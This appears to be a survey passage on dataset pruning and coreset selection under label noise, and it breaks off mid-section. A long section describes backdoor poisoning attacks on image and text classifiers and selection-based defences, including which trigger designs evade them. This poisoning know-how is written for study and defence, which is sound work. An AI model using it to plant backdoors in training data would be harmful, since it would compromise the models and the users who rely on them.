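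Dataset cartography, which Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, works with probabilities and adds a second measurement. The first is the average probability of the given label, which *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) writes as

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{t}(y \mid x).$$

The second, called variability, is the standard deviation of the same probabilities. Examples with a high average are "easy to learn", those with a low average and little variability are "hard to learn", and those with high variability are "ambiguous". If the label's probability is 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 at four checks during training, the average is 0.5 and the variability about 0.25, so the example is ambiguous. Probabilities of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.03 have an average of 0.05 and a variability of 0.03, so that example is hard to learn.

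Cartography can therefore separate many ambiguous images from wrong labels. It is less useful for rare examples, because an example the network learns only near the end of training has much the same low, flat curve as a mislabelled one. AUM should do somewhat better with rare examples, because they may have no strong rival class, and their margins would then stay near zero instead of becoming very negative.

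### Evidence from the other examples

Confident learning, a method by Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), uses predictions from a network that has not trained on the example in question. For each class $j$, it sets a threshold equal to the average probability of $j$ among the examples labelled $j$:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} p_j(x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of those examples. Among the classes whose probability for an image reaches their threshold, the method takes the most probable one. If that class differs from the label, it flags the image. If the threshold for "bird" is 0.7, a picture labelled "dog" with a probability of 0.75 for "bird" counts as an error, and one with 0.6 does not.

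This rule doesn't flag rare images that don't closely resemble any class, because no class reaches its threshold, but it does flag rare images that look like typical members of another class. Freese and Theunissen note in their review of earlier work that removing the examples flagged by confident learning improved accuracy more than removing random ones.

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, let the network memorise the suspect example first and then watch how quickly it forgets:

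1. Divide the training set at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a network on A until it classifies every example in A correctly, including those with wrong labels.
3. Continue training the same network on B alone, and check the examples in A after every epoch.
4. For each example in A, record the epoch after which the network never again predicts its given label. This is the second-split forgetting time.

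They also record the learning time, the epoch in step 2 after which the network always classifies the example correctly. To get scores for B, they swap the halves.

Maini and colleagues define a mislabelled example as one whose label they have changed to a random wrong class. Their rare examples come from subgroups that have only a handful of members, however large the dataset is. Their third, looser category is complex examples, which come from subgroups that take more data or a more complicated rule to learn.

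The method relies on B containing plenty of ordinary birds but few or no examples like the rare one. Training on the ordinary birds moves the network's prediction for the mislabelled bird back towards "bird", while nothing in B consistently moves its prediction for the rare example away from that example's label.

### A theorem about forgetting

Maini and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear classifier with two classes. Each example is a vector of $d$ numbers, equal to its group's average plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. A group's average equals $\mu$ on $k$ coordinates of its own and zero everywhere else. Both halves contain $n$ examples from two large groups, one per class. A also contains one mislabelled example from the first large group and one rare example from a group of its own, while B contains neither kind.

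Let $a$ be the classifier's output for an example, with a positive sign as long as the prediction matches the given label. After $T$ steps of training on A, both unusual examples have an $a$ of about $\log T$. Training on B then adds multiples of B's examples to the classifier's weights. If $b_1$ is the total of these multiples for the first large group, then, leaving out small constants,

$$a_{\text{mislabelled}} \approx \log T - k\mu^2 b_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad a_{\text{rare}} \approx \log T + \text{noise}.$$

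The mislabelled example overlaps with every correctly labelled member of its own group, and each overlap lowers $a$. The rare example shares no informative coordinates with anything in B, so its $a$ only drifts at random. The theorem concludes that, with high probability, at some point the classifier has switched to the true label for the mislabelled example but still classifies the rare one correctly. The probability of failure is at most

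$$c_0\,e^{-s} + c_1\,e^{-cd}, \qquad s = \frac{1}{c\,d}\left(\frac{k\mu\Delta}{\sigma}\right)^{2},$$

where $c$, $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants and $\Delta$ is the first group's share of the multiples, normally about a half. This shrinks as $d$ grows if the informative coordinates remain a fixed share of the total. With unlimited training the classifier forgets the rare example too, but its prediction there becomes a coin toss, whereas the mislabelled example gets its true label. It does not forget complex examples, provided that B contains others from the same groups.

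The theorem's assumptions are strong. The groups must stand out clearly from the noise, and $d$ must be at least of the order of $n^2 \log n$, which for 1,000 examples means several million dimensions. The theorem also assumes that B is clean, whereas a random split of a noisy dataset leaves wrong labels in both halves. It guarantees only that there is a moment at which the wrong label has been forgotten and the rare example has not. The evidence for the usual summary, "wrong labels are forgotten much faster", comes from experiments.

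### How well forgetting time detects errors

Maini and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in both halves of several datasets and compared scores by AUROC. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. "Average probability" is the same quantity cartography uses.

| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.300 | 0.377 |
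| Learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.973 |
| Average probability of the label | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.965 |
| Number of epochs classified correctly | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.998 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| Learning and forgetting time combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.998 |

In Maini and colleagues' own results, at least one score from ordinary training did slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, although they describe forgetting time as better than the alternatives on every dataset. The score that combines learning and forgetting times is the strongest, which suggests that the two carry partly different information.

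The forgetting-event results also help explain why studies of that score disagree. On CIFAR-100 and MNIST, the AUROC was below 0.5, so mislabelled examples tended to have fewer forgetting events than correctly labelled ones. Maini and colleagues think this is because the network learns mislabelled examples late and has little time left to forget them.

Forgetting time has a clearer advantage when it picks out correct examples by mistake, because the network can usually do without them. When Maini and colleagues removed the examples learnt last from CIFAR-10 with its original labels, accuracy fell much more than when they removed random ones. Removing the examples forgotten fastest did less harm than random removal, and it improved accuracy when 10% of the labels were wrong.

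In one test of rare examples, the classes of CIFAR-100 were merged into 20 larger ones, each with five subclasses of about 500, 250, 125, 60 and 30 images. Over 20 runs with different random choices, learning time depended strongly on subclass size, while forgetting time hardly did. A rule based on learning time would therefore remove the smallest subclasses first.

Some minority examples are still at risk of being removed. In a network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes, the images it forgot earliest included horses against blue backgrounds and aeroplanes against green ones. Their labels were right, but the network had used the background as a shortcut. Cleaning the dataset by forgetting time would remove the images that don't fit the shortcut and probably make the network depend on it more.

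The method also misses wrong labels within rare subgroups. In a simulation, Maini and colleagues gave rare examples wrong labels, and the network forgot them about as slowly as rare examples with correct labels, because B contained too few correctly labelled examples from the same subgroups to reveal the error.

Forgetting time also depends on the learning rate in the second stage. The network forgets almost nothing if the rate is very low and everything if it is very high. At reasonable settings, forgetting-time scores were fairly stable, with a correlation of about 0.8 between runs, compared with just over 0.5 for learning time.

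### Cutting the hardest slice and sampling the rest evenly

The methods so far try to judge each example. *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates* instead presents a method that knowingly loses some good hard examples and tries to limit the damage. It removes a fixed share $\beta$ of the dataset from the hard end of an existing difficulty score. It then divides the remaining range of scores into 50 bands of equal width and gives each band an equal part of the budget. It samples at random within each band, starting with the band that has the fewest examples. If a band is too small to use its allowance, the unused part goes to the other bands.

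Suppose there are only three bands, with 100, 1,000 and 4,000 examples, and a budget of 1,500. The method first allots 500 to each band. The smallest band has only 100, so the method takes 700 from each of the other two. It keeps 100% of the first band, 70% of the second and 17.5% of the third. It removes the smallest fraction from sparse bands, which often contain the harder examples, but still keeps some examples from every band.

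The two steps need each other. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, using forgetting scores:

| Keep fraction | Random | Hardest kept | Easiest kept | Even sampling, no cutoff | Cutoff and even sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.3% | 95.4% | 91.5% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% | 95.0% |
| 30% | 90.9% | 90.6% | 85.6% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
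| 20% | 88.0% | 62.7% | 81.0% | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 34.0% | 80.6% | 59.4% | 85.7% |

The first row shows the accuracy lost by treating every hard example as an error. Removing the hardest 30% of examples resulted in accuracy almost 3 points lower than removing a random 30%, and the gap widened to 5 points when half the data was removed.

The best cutoff, $\beta$, depends mostly on the size of the subset. On CIFAR-10 it was 0 when at least 50% of the data was kept, 10% when 30% or 20% was kept, and 30% when 10% was kept. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 10% to 50% as the subset shrank. It isn't plausible that half of CIFAR-100 is mislabelled, so the 50% cutoff mainly saves a small budget for typical images. $\beta$ is therefore a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong. If it is too low for a noisy dataset, the remaining errors are likely to lie in the sparse hard bands, where sampling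 evenly across bands keeps nearly everything, and the enrichment factor could be well above 1. These values of $\beta$ were found by a search in steps of 10 percentage points, which requires training many networks and comparing them on trustworthy labels.

Cho and colleagues' 2025 sampling rule, which favours easier images, reached 87.0% accuracy at a keep fraction of 10%, compared with 85.7% for coverage-centric selection. This difference may come from the training set-up, because random selection also did better in Cho and colleagues' experiments, at 83.7% compared with 79.0% in the earlier ones. Coverage-centric selection beat its random baseline by almost 7 points, while the newer rule beat its own by about 3.

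*SubZeroCore* (2025) saves more work by choosing a subset for coverage and density without training a network. It calculates its one setting from the size of the dataset and the amount of pruning, so it needs no search for a cutoff. But without training, it has no learning curves or forgetting times to distinguish a wrong label from a rare example.

### Keeping errors that training can correct

Discarding wrong labels may be unnecessary if the training method can correct them. Re-labelling methods such as DivideMix and SOP+ use a given label only when the network's prediction is confident enough. They also require the network to make the same prediction for different distorted versions of an image. A distorted picture of a mislabelled bird looks much like distorted pictures of correctly labelled birds, so the network's prediction for it moves towards "bird".

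Park, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Data Pruning under Label Noise via Maximizing Re-labeling Accuracy*, designed a selection rule for this kind of training. Their method, Prune4ReL, trains a network briefly and then measures how much support a subset $S$ gives to each example $x_i$ in the full dataset:

$$\hat{C}(x_i; S) = \sum_{x_j \in S,\ \text{sim}(x_i,x_j)\ge\tau} \text{sim}(x_i,x_j)\, C(x_j).$$

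Here $\text{sim}$ is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of two distorted images, $\tau$ is the minimum similarity for two images to count as neighbours, and $C(x_j)$ is the network's highest class probability for $x_j$. On CIFAR-10, re-labelling fixed wrong labels much more often for examples with high support than for those with low support, although the benefit levelled off.

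Prune4ReL then looks for the subset that maximises the sum of $\tanh(\hat{C})$ over all training examples. Because tanh levels off, each additional neighbour adds less to an example's term in the sum. If the neighbours are identical to the example and fully confident, the first adds 0.76, the second 0.20 and the third 0.03. The method therefore spreads its choices across the data instead of selecting many near-duplicates. It adds one example at a time, and Park and colleagues prove that this greedy procedure reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

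They tested the method on the labels that Wei and colleagues collected. The following results are for the worst version of CIFAR-10, with about 40% wrong labels, a keep fraction of 20% and SOP+ training:

| Selection rule | Wrong labels in the subset | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 0.8% | 78.8% |
| Random | about 40% | 81.9% |
| K-centre greedy | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| Most forgotten | 37.7% | 71.1% |
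| Highest GraNd | 91.5% | 15.4% |
| Prune4ReL | 38.7% | 82.7% |

A version of Prune4ReL that balances the classes reached 84.9%. The lowest-loss subset had almost no wrong labels but still did worse than a random one, presumably because it contained only easy images. With 80% of the same data, however, ordinary training did better on a low-loss subset (76.4%) than on a random one (67.5%). With SOP+, the figures were 92.3% and 91.8%. Removing wrong labels thus matters a lot when training treats every label as correct, but very little when it can correct them.

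Prune4ReL also keeps errors that are easier to correct. On the version with 18% wrong labels, again keeping 20% of the examples, the Prune4ReL subset and the most-forgotten subset both had 17% wrong labels. SOP+ corrected 90.3% of the wrong labels in the Prune4ReL subset and 61.7% in the most-forgotten subset. If SOP+ changed no correct labels to wrong ones, about 1.7% of the labels in the Prune4ReL subset remained wrong, compared with 6.5% in the most-forgotten subset.

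When Prune4ReL kept 80% of the data, 22.5% of the labels in its subset were wrong. This is the highest share possible when 18% of the original labels are wrong, so the method must have kept practically all the errors and discarded only correct examples. The table of subset contents isn't fully reliable, since one figure for another method implies more wrong labels than CIFAR-100 contained. But the rise fits Prune4ReL's formula, which doesn't compare an example's prediction with its given label. Once the common images have enough support, the method should start selecting isolated ones, including rare examples and isolated errors. Anyone who used ordinary training on such a subset would face an enrichment factor of 1.25.

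Prune4ReL's advantage over random selection is modest on larger datasets. On ImageNet with 20% artificial label errors, its balanced version reached 30.2% accuracy with 5% of the data kept and 60.0% with 40% kept, while random subsets gave 27.8% and 59.2%. Park and colleagues did not compare it with coverage-centric selection.

### What the averages can hide

Accuracy for all these methods is averaged over a whole test set, so it barely reflects performance on rare classes. If a subgroup makes up 1% of the test images and accuracy on it drops from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 points. When AUM removed 13% of CIFAR-100 and reduced the error by 1.2 points, a loss of that size could have gone unnoticed. Pleiss and colleagues warn that automatic cleaning could create or amplify biases in a dataset.

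There is good evidence that pruning rules based on slow learning would remove the smallest groups first, but it is still unclear how much accuracy on rare classes would fall. Maini and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but their experiment with unequal subclasses tracked how quickly the network learnt and forgot each group, not how accurately it classified the group after pruning.

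## Why backdoored samples often look easy, and what ranking rules do with them

Wrong labels are hard to learn because the rest of the data contradicts them, but usually nothing in the data contradicts a backdoor trigger. If an attacker puts the same small patch on 2,500 images and labels them all "aeroplane", nothing in the dataset links the patch to any other class, because no clean image contains it. The network can learn the link between patch and label early. It then classifies the patched images as aeroplanes with high confidence, so they count as easy by most difficulty scores.

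### How a network learns a trigger

A toy classifier shows how this happens. Suppose its score for the target class has two parts. One depends on the ordinary content of the image, and the other is a weight $w$ that counts only when the trigger is present. Under the usual training loss, one pass through the data changes this weight by about

$$\Delta w = \eta \sum_{i \in P} (1 - p_i),$$

where $P$ is the set of poisoned samples, $p_i$ is the probability that the classifier currently gives the target class on sample $i$, and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. Clean images don't appear in the sum because they don't contain the trigger. At first, $p_i$ is close to 0 for most poisoned samples, so 2,500 of them increase the weight ten times as fast as 250 would. Once the weight outweighs the image content, $p_i$ rises towards 1 for all the poisoned samples at about the same time.

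Real networks have no single weight for the trigger, but their gradients show a similar pattern. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of backdoor attacks and defences, measured how closely gradients agree within a group of examples. The gradients of poisoned samples agreed much more than those of clean ones at every poisoning rate, especially in the early epochs. Its explanation is that the poisoned samples all lead to the same class, while the clean ones lead to many.

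*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked the average training loss under nine attacks. In every case, the loss fell much faster on backdoored images than on clean ones in the first few epochs, and it fell fastest for the most successful attacks. *DLP* (2024) similarly found that, early in training, the network was more accurate and more confident on poisoned samples than on clean ones, both for an attack that changes labels and for a clean-label attack, which leaves them unchanged. The clean-label result is weaker evidence because those images belong to the target class, and the network could classify many of them from their content.

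### When poisoned samples look hard

These results are averages. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* reports that some backdoored images keep a high loss, and that after about 20 epochs many clean images have a low loss too, so the difference in loss is most useful early in training. In some *BackdoorBench* tests with BadNets, the original patch attack, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned samples than on clean ones, yet the network still learned the backdoor.

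The toy equation suggests that a network learns a trigger more slowly when there are few poisoned samples, or when their triggers or labels differ. There is some evidence for each of these effects. According to *BackdoorBench*, the loss on poisoned samples generally falls faster at higher poisoning rates and with stronger triggers. Zhao and Wressnegger put one of four triggers, chosen at random, on each poisoned image, and the network became confident about these images more slowly than about images that all had the same trigger. They also gave random labels to 10–50% of the poisoned samples, and the network was often less certain about the poisoned samples than about the clean ones during the first 30 epochs.

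An easy-first rule can remove a backdoor when very few samples are poisoned. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, added 250 watermarked images to CIFAR-10, about 0.5% of the dataset. Early in training, their network was less accurate on these images than on clean ones. In each of four short rounds, they trained a network briefly, discarded the 2% of examples with the highest loss and started again with a new network. They then did a full training run. In four tests, the share of watermarked test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class fell from 96–98% to between 0.1% and 1.3%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at about 90%.

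Shen and Sanghavi report poor results without stopping each round early, presumably because longer training gave the network time to learn the watermark. The same poisoned image can therefore be hard at epoch 5 and easy at epoch 50, so whether a ranking rule keeps it depends on when the image is scored.

### Nine selection rules on a poisoned dataset

Rules that keep hard examples should remove some backdoored samples, although nobody designed them for this purpose. Zhao and Wressnegger tested nine selection rules on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 5%. Their main test used the Blend attack, which overlays a faint picture of Hello Kitty on each poisoned image and changes its label. They ran each rule five times at each coreset size.

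Three of the rules measure how uncertain the network is and ignore the label. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, and $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the two highest probabilities, the scores are

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c, \qquad M = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}, \qquad L = 1 - p_{(1)}.$$

The entropy rule keeps images with a high $H$, the margin rule those with a small $M$, and the least-confidence rule those with a high $L$. $M$ differs from the margin in AUM, which compares the given label's score with the highest score among the other labels.

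Forgetting, GraNd and EL2N use the label. The other three rules are k-centre greedy; DeepFool, which selects images close to the boundary between classes; and Glister, which selects a subset to help the model perform well on new data.

| Rule | Result under the Blend attack |
|---|---|
| Entropy, margin, least confidence | Good accuracy and less than 5% poison, but large differences between runs |
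| Forgetting, GraNd | Good accuracy and more stable results, but no reliable protection from the backdoor |
| EL2N | Good accuracy and 2–6% attack success, although the coreset still contained poison |
| K-centre greedy, DeepFool, Glister | Unstable results, high attack success or a large loss of accuracy, depending on the rule |

The uncertainty rules had an enrichment factor below 1, meaning the subsets they selected had a lower poisoning rate than the full dataset, as the early-learning results would predict. But the attack may still work if hundreds of poisoned images remain.

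Zhao and Wressnegger attribute the unstable results to scoring the images at a single point late in training. By then the network is nearly as certain about many clean images as about the poisoned ones, so small fluctuations can change which images a rule selects. EL2N was more stable because their version summed errors over many epochs, and a version based on one epoch at a time did worse.

Paul and colleagues measured EL2N at a single early epoch, so the good result under Blend may not apply to the usual version.

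Even the cumulative version failed against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image instead of adding a visible pattern. Networks learn this backdoor more slowly, which probably explains the failure. Until the network has learnt the trigger, a warped bird labelled "aeroplane" is just a mislabelled bird, so its EL2N is very high, but afterwards it is close to 0.

Suppose a backdoored sample's score is 1.3 before the network learns the trigger and 0.05 afterwards. Over 40 epochs, the average is 0.11 if the network learns the trigger after 2 epochs, but 0.68 if it takes 20. A correctly labelled image scores about 0.68 when the network splits its probability evenly between two classes. A hardest-first rule could easily keep a backdoored sample with that score.

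### Adding up entropy

Zhao and Wressnegger then summed each of the three uncertainty scores over many epochs. When they kept 40% of the data, selecting by cumulative entropy or cumulative margin removed nearly all the Blend poison, while cumulative least confidence left a lot of it. Across coreset sizes, cumulative entropy gave the lowest poisoning rate of the three and the highest accuracy.

The cumulative entropy of image $x_i$ over $T$ epochs is

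$$\text{CENT}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{H_t(x_i) - \min_j H_t(x_j)}{\max_j H_t(x_j) - \min_j H_t(x_j)}.$$

Here $H_t(x_i)$ is the entropy of the network's prediction at epoch $t$. The fraction rescales it so that the most certain image in the dataset scores 0 and the least certain scores 1. Entropies tend to shrink as training continues, so without this step the early epochs would count for more than the later ones. The selection rule keeps the images with the highest totals.

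Entropy differs from EL2N mainly in that it ignores the label, as these values for ten classes show:

| The network's prediction | Entropy | EL2N if the label is a predicted class | EL2N if it is another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| 90% on one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.54 | 0.11 | 1.34 |
| 50% on each of two classes | 0.69 | 0.71 | 1.22 |
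| 10% on every class | 2.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

This may be why cumulative entropy copes better with backdoors that the network learns slowly. If a clear picture of a bird carries a trigger and is labelled as an aeroplane, its entropy is high only while the network's prediction changes from bird to aeroplane. Entropy is low before and after the change because the network's predictions are confident. The picture's EL2N score is high for the whole period before the network learns the trigger.

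Entropy alone was still not enough against WaNet. Keeping 40% of the samples greatly weakened the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but at 50% the attack success rate was still fairly high.

### A defence based on cumulative entropy

To deal with such attacks, Zhao and Wressnegger built a full defence around the score:

1. **Warm-up.** Train a network on the whole poisoned dataset for 10 epochs. Calculate the average entropy of the images it classifies correctly, and count how many images score above that average. This count becomes the size of the coreset.
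2. **Selection.** Continue for another 40 epochs. In each one, train on the whole dataset, make the network less certain about the images with above-average entropy, and then add every image's new entropy to its total.
3. **Retraining.** Keep the images with the highest totals and train a new network on them from scratch.

Zhao and Wressnegger call the middle part of the selection step unlearning. It aims to make the network even less certain about hard clean images while keeping it confident about poisoned ones. It trains the network on softened labels, which in the ten-class case give the labelled class a probability of 19% and each of the others 9%. A lower learning rate and a penalty on large weight changes prevent this training from damaging the rest of the model. In the WaNet tests, the warm-up reduced the share of poison in the coreset, and unlearning reduced it further.

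The coreset size set by the warm-up varies widely between datasets. Under the Blend attack, the defence kept about 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of GTSRB (traffic signs) and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Using only correctly classified images to set the cutoff matters most on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. When Zhao and Wressnegger included misclassified images, the defence kept only 49% of that dataset, and accuracy was 38.5% instead of 61.1%.

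They tested the defence on CIFAR-10 against eight attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 5%. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 95% of the time. With the defence, the average attack success rate was 1.84% and the worst was 5.71%. Average accuracy was 94.38%, compared with 94.41% for undefended networks. Even a clean network with this accuracy would assign about 0.6% of images from other classes to the target class if its errors were spread evenly over the classes.

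The poisoning rate in the coresets ranged from 0 to 0.54%. In five of the eight cases it was 0.01% or less. The other three were:

| Attack | Poisoning rate in the coreset | Approximate number of poisoned images left | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 0.20% | 60 | 0.89% |
| Low Frequency | 0.19% | 50 | 3.04% |
| Adaptive Blend | 0.54% | 150 | 5.71% |

Since the attacker began with 2,500 poisoned images, even the Adaptive Blend coreset has an enrichment factor of only 0.11. In Adaptive Blend, each poisoned training image contains only a random part of the trigger, so the network has a less consistent pattern to learn. The number of surviving poisoned images doesn't determine the backdoor's strength by itself. In the table, slightly fewer images survived from the Low Frequency attack than from WaNet, but they left a stronger backdoor.

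The five earlier defences in the comparison, which also train on poisoned data without a clean reference set, each let at least one attack succeed more than half the time. Cumulative entropy also worked well on the other image datasets, although Adaptive Blend succeeded 7.94% of the time on GTSRB. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.77%, about the same as with ordinary training. The whole procedure took slightly less time than ordinary training on CIFAR-10 because the final network trains on only about half the data.

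The defence was somewhat weaker when there was less poison to learn from. At a poisoning rate of 1%, it sometimes kept several poisoned images, but the attack success rate stayed below 5%. It did less well in a test on text, where the model classified sentences as positive or negative. An attack triggered by a rare word succeeded 4.9% of the time, and one triggered by a particular sentence structure succeeded 12.7% of the time.

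Zhao and Wressnegger acknowledge that they have no theory to explain when the method works. Their experiments show that it can handle a range of known attacks, but they don't show that backdoored samples must have low cumulative entropy.

### Backdoored samples that the network forgets

Forgetting counts suggest that not all poisoned samples are easy. In *Explore the Effect of Data Selection on Poison Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) counted forgetting events among poisoned CIFAR-10 images at a 5% poisoning rate. Averaged over five runs, the network forgot roughly 38% of them at least once, and these samples contributed most to the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the trigger interacts with the individual image, since an image that matters with one trigger may not matter with another.

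A rule that discards only unforgettable examples still keeps the poisoned images that the network forgets during training. Toneva and colleagues found that 31.3% of the clean CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable. Suppose the same share applies to the clean images in a dataset of 50,000 that includes 2,500 poisoned ones, and the network forgets 38% of the poisoned images. The rule then keeps about 32,600 clean images and 950 poisoned ones. The poisoning rate falls from 5% to 2.8%, an enrichment factor of about 0.57.

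This calculation is rough because the two studies used different networks. It also assumes that the network learnt every poisoned image it never forgot. Any poisoned images it never learnt would also stay in the coreset, since the original ranking treats them as infinitely forgettable.

The attack could lose much less strength than the enrichment factor and lower poisoning rate suggest, because the rule removes the 1,550 poisoned images that contribute least to it and keeps the 950 that contribute most. This is consistent with Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison, in which ranking by forgetting gave stable accuracy but didn't reliably stop the Blend backdoor.

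Since the same rule keeps practically all random label errors, it would raise the mislabelling rate while lowering the poisoning rate.

### How removing label errors can concentrate backdoors

Reversing the ranking removes label errors. Many methods for training on noisy labels similarly treat examples with a low loss as clean. The survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) calls this the small-loss trick. In one well-known version, Co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each selects low-loss examples for the other to train on. The trick works because networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones. If the network also learns the backdoor early, the poisoned samples have a low loss and are treated as clean.

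Suppose a dataset of 50,000 images contains 5,000 wrong labels and 2,500 backdoored samples. If a score ranked every backdoored sample as easy and every wrong label as hard, keeping the easiest half would remove all the wrong labels but double the poisoning rate from 5% to 10%. Keeping the hardest half would remove all the backdoored samples but double the mislabelling rate from 10% to 20%. Real scores don't separate the groups this cleanly, but whenever they tend to rank backdoored samples as easier and wrong labels as harder, keeping either half still reduces one problem and worsens the other.

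Zhao and Wressnegger observed the first part of this conflict in a separate paper, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026). After training on a poisoned dataset, they took the half with the lowest loss and found that its poisoning rate was higher than that of the full set. They did this to find and remove the poisoned samples. Someone using the same half as a cleaned training set would keep the backdoor. The network would train on most of the same poisoned images but only about half as many clean ones, which would make the attack stronger, though we can only infer by how much.

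The opposite rule has the opposite problem. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, tested a method that looks for clean data by keeping the examples with the highest loss after five epochs. They selected 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, with equal numbers from each class, and repeated the test on three ten-class subsets of ImageNet. These are the resulting enrichment factors:

| Bad samples | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset 1 | ImageNet subset 2 | ImageNet subset 3 |
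|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong labels | 4.51 | 3.66 | 2.91 | 2.34 |
| BadNets, one target class | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Blended trigger, one target class | 1.61 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| BadNets, several target classes | 0.70 | 2.71 | 3.16 | 0.89 |

In the CIFAR-10 test with random errors, 20% of the original labels were wrong, so a factor of 4.51 means about 90% of the supposedly clean subset was mislabelled. On ImageNet, the rule more than doubled the share of wrong labels, but it cut the share of backdoored samples by about half or more when the attack had a single target class.

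The last row shows that the rule is not reliable for every backdoor. When triggered images from different classes get different target labels, the network has to recognise both the trigger and the original content. The high-loss rule concentrated these samples in two of the ImageNet subsets, as the toy model would predict for inconsistent labels, but not in the other tests.

The CIFAR-10 results call for some caution because the factor for the blended trigger with one target class varied widely between runs, and another figure in the same set is higher than is possible at the poisoning rate used. The conflict is clearer in the ImageNet results, although the poisoning rates were high, with a third of the target class backdoored in the single-target tests.

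A two-sided rule could discard both the hardest and the easiest examples. This would work in the idealised dataset above if someone knew roughly how many bad samples of each kind there were. But the easiest examples also include many typical clean images, which small coresets need most. The rule would probably also miss many of the poisoned samples that the network forgets, which matter most to the attack.

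Coverage-centric selection is a milder version of this, because it cuts the hardest examples and keeps only a small fraction of the plentiful easy ones. This should also reduce the number of backdoored samples among the easy ones. But if all 2,500 poisoned images are in the easiest band and the method keeps 17.5% of that band, as in the three-band example, about 440 would remain.

Cumulative entropy might avoid part of the conflict because it ignores the label. While the network confidently classifies a mislabelled bird as a bird, the image has low entropy and the rule tends to discard it. Once the network begins to memorise the wrong label, its prediction splits between two classes, which raises the entropy, and the rule tends to keep the image. The result would probably depend on how quickly the network memorises errors during the 50 epochs of warm-up and selection. Zhao and Wressnegger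 did not test the defence on accidental label errors.

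## Coresets built on coverage and gradient matching: outliers, clusters and weights

Unlike difficulty and uncertainty scores, which are computed for each example separately, coverage and gradient-matching methods choose examples by where they lie relative to the rest of the data. How these methods treat a bad sample therefore depends on whether it is far from everything else or surrounded by similar examples. Random errors tend to be scattered, while the samples in a backdoor attack share a trigger and a label and can form a dense group.

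### Picking the farthest point

K-centre selection looks for $k$ examples such that no example in the dataset is far from its nearest chosen one:

$$\min_{|S|\le k}\ \max_i\ \min_{j\in S}\ d(x_i,x_j).$$

The usual greedy version repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. Suppose the dataset is 99 points at 0 and one at 100. If the rule starts at 0, it picks the point at 100 next. If that point is a typing error, the error makes up 1% of the data but half of a two-point coreset, an enrichment factor of 50.

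Greedy k-centre also selects outliers from sets of photographs. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows images it chose from an ordinary dataset, including aeroplanes against dark green or black backgrounds and cars partly hidden by bushes. When some of the images were corrupted, the coreset filled with noisy, blurred and distorted ones. Small coresets gave poor accuracy in both cases.

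K-centre measures distances between features, which the network computes from the image alone, so a wrong label does not make an image an outlier. A clear picture of a dog labelled "ship" still lies among the other dogs. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that k-centre kept wrong labels in almost exactly their original proportion. A trigger does change the image, and Zhao and Wressnegger argue that a selection rule is more likely to include poison if it covers the whole dataset.

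K-centre can also leave a few examples uncovered. *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) describes a version that searches for the smallest radius at which the chosen examples cover all but a fixed number of outliers. The paper set this limit at one in 10,000, or 5 images in a dataset of 50,000. A backdoor attack at a 5% poisoning rate would poison 2,500 of those images. Raising the limit to 2,500 would also allow the method to leave that many rare but correct images uncovered.

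### Sampling by sensitivity

Sensitivity sampling chooses examples at random, but gives a better chance to those that could matter most. An example's sensitivity is the largest share of the total loss that it can account for under any setting $\theta$ of the model:

$$\sigma_i = \max_{\theta}\ \frac{f(x_i,\theta)}{\sum_j f(x_j,\theta)},$$

where $f(x_i,\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) credits the idea to Langberg and Schulman, who introduced it in 2010. As *Sensitivity Sampling for k-Means* (2024) explains, the method draws examples with probabilities proportional to their sensitivities and then weights each one by the inverse of its probability.

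In the example of 99 points at 0 and one at 100, let the model be a single centre $c$ and the loss the squared distance to it. With the centre at 0, the outlier accounts for the entire loss, so its sensitivity is 1. A point at 0 matters most when the centre is at 100, but it then shares the loss equally with 98 others. With ten draws, the method works out as follows:

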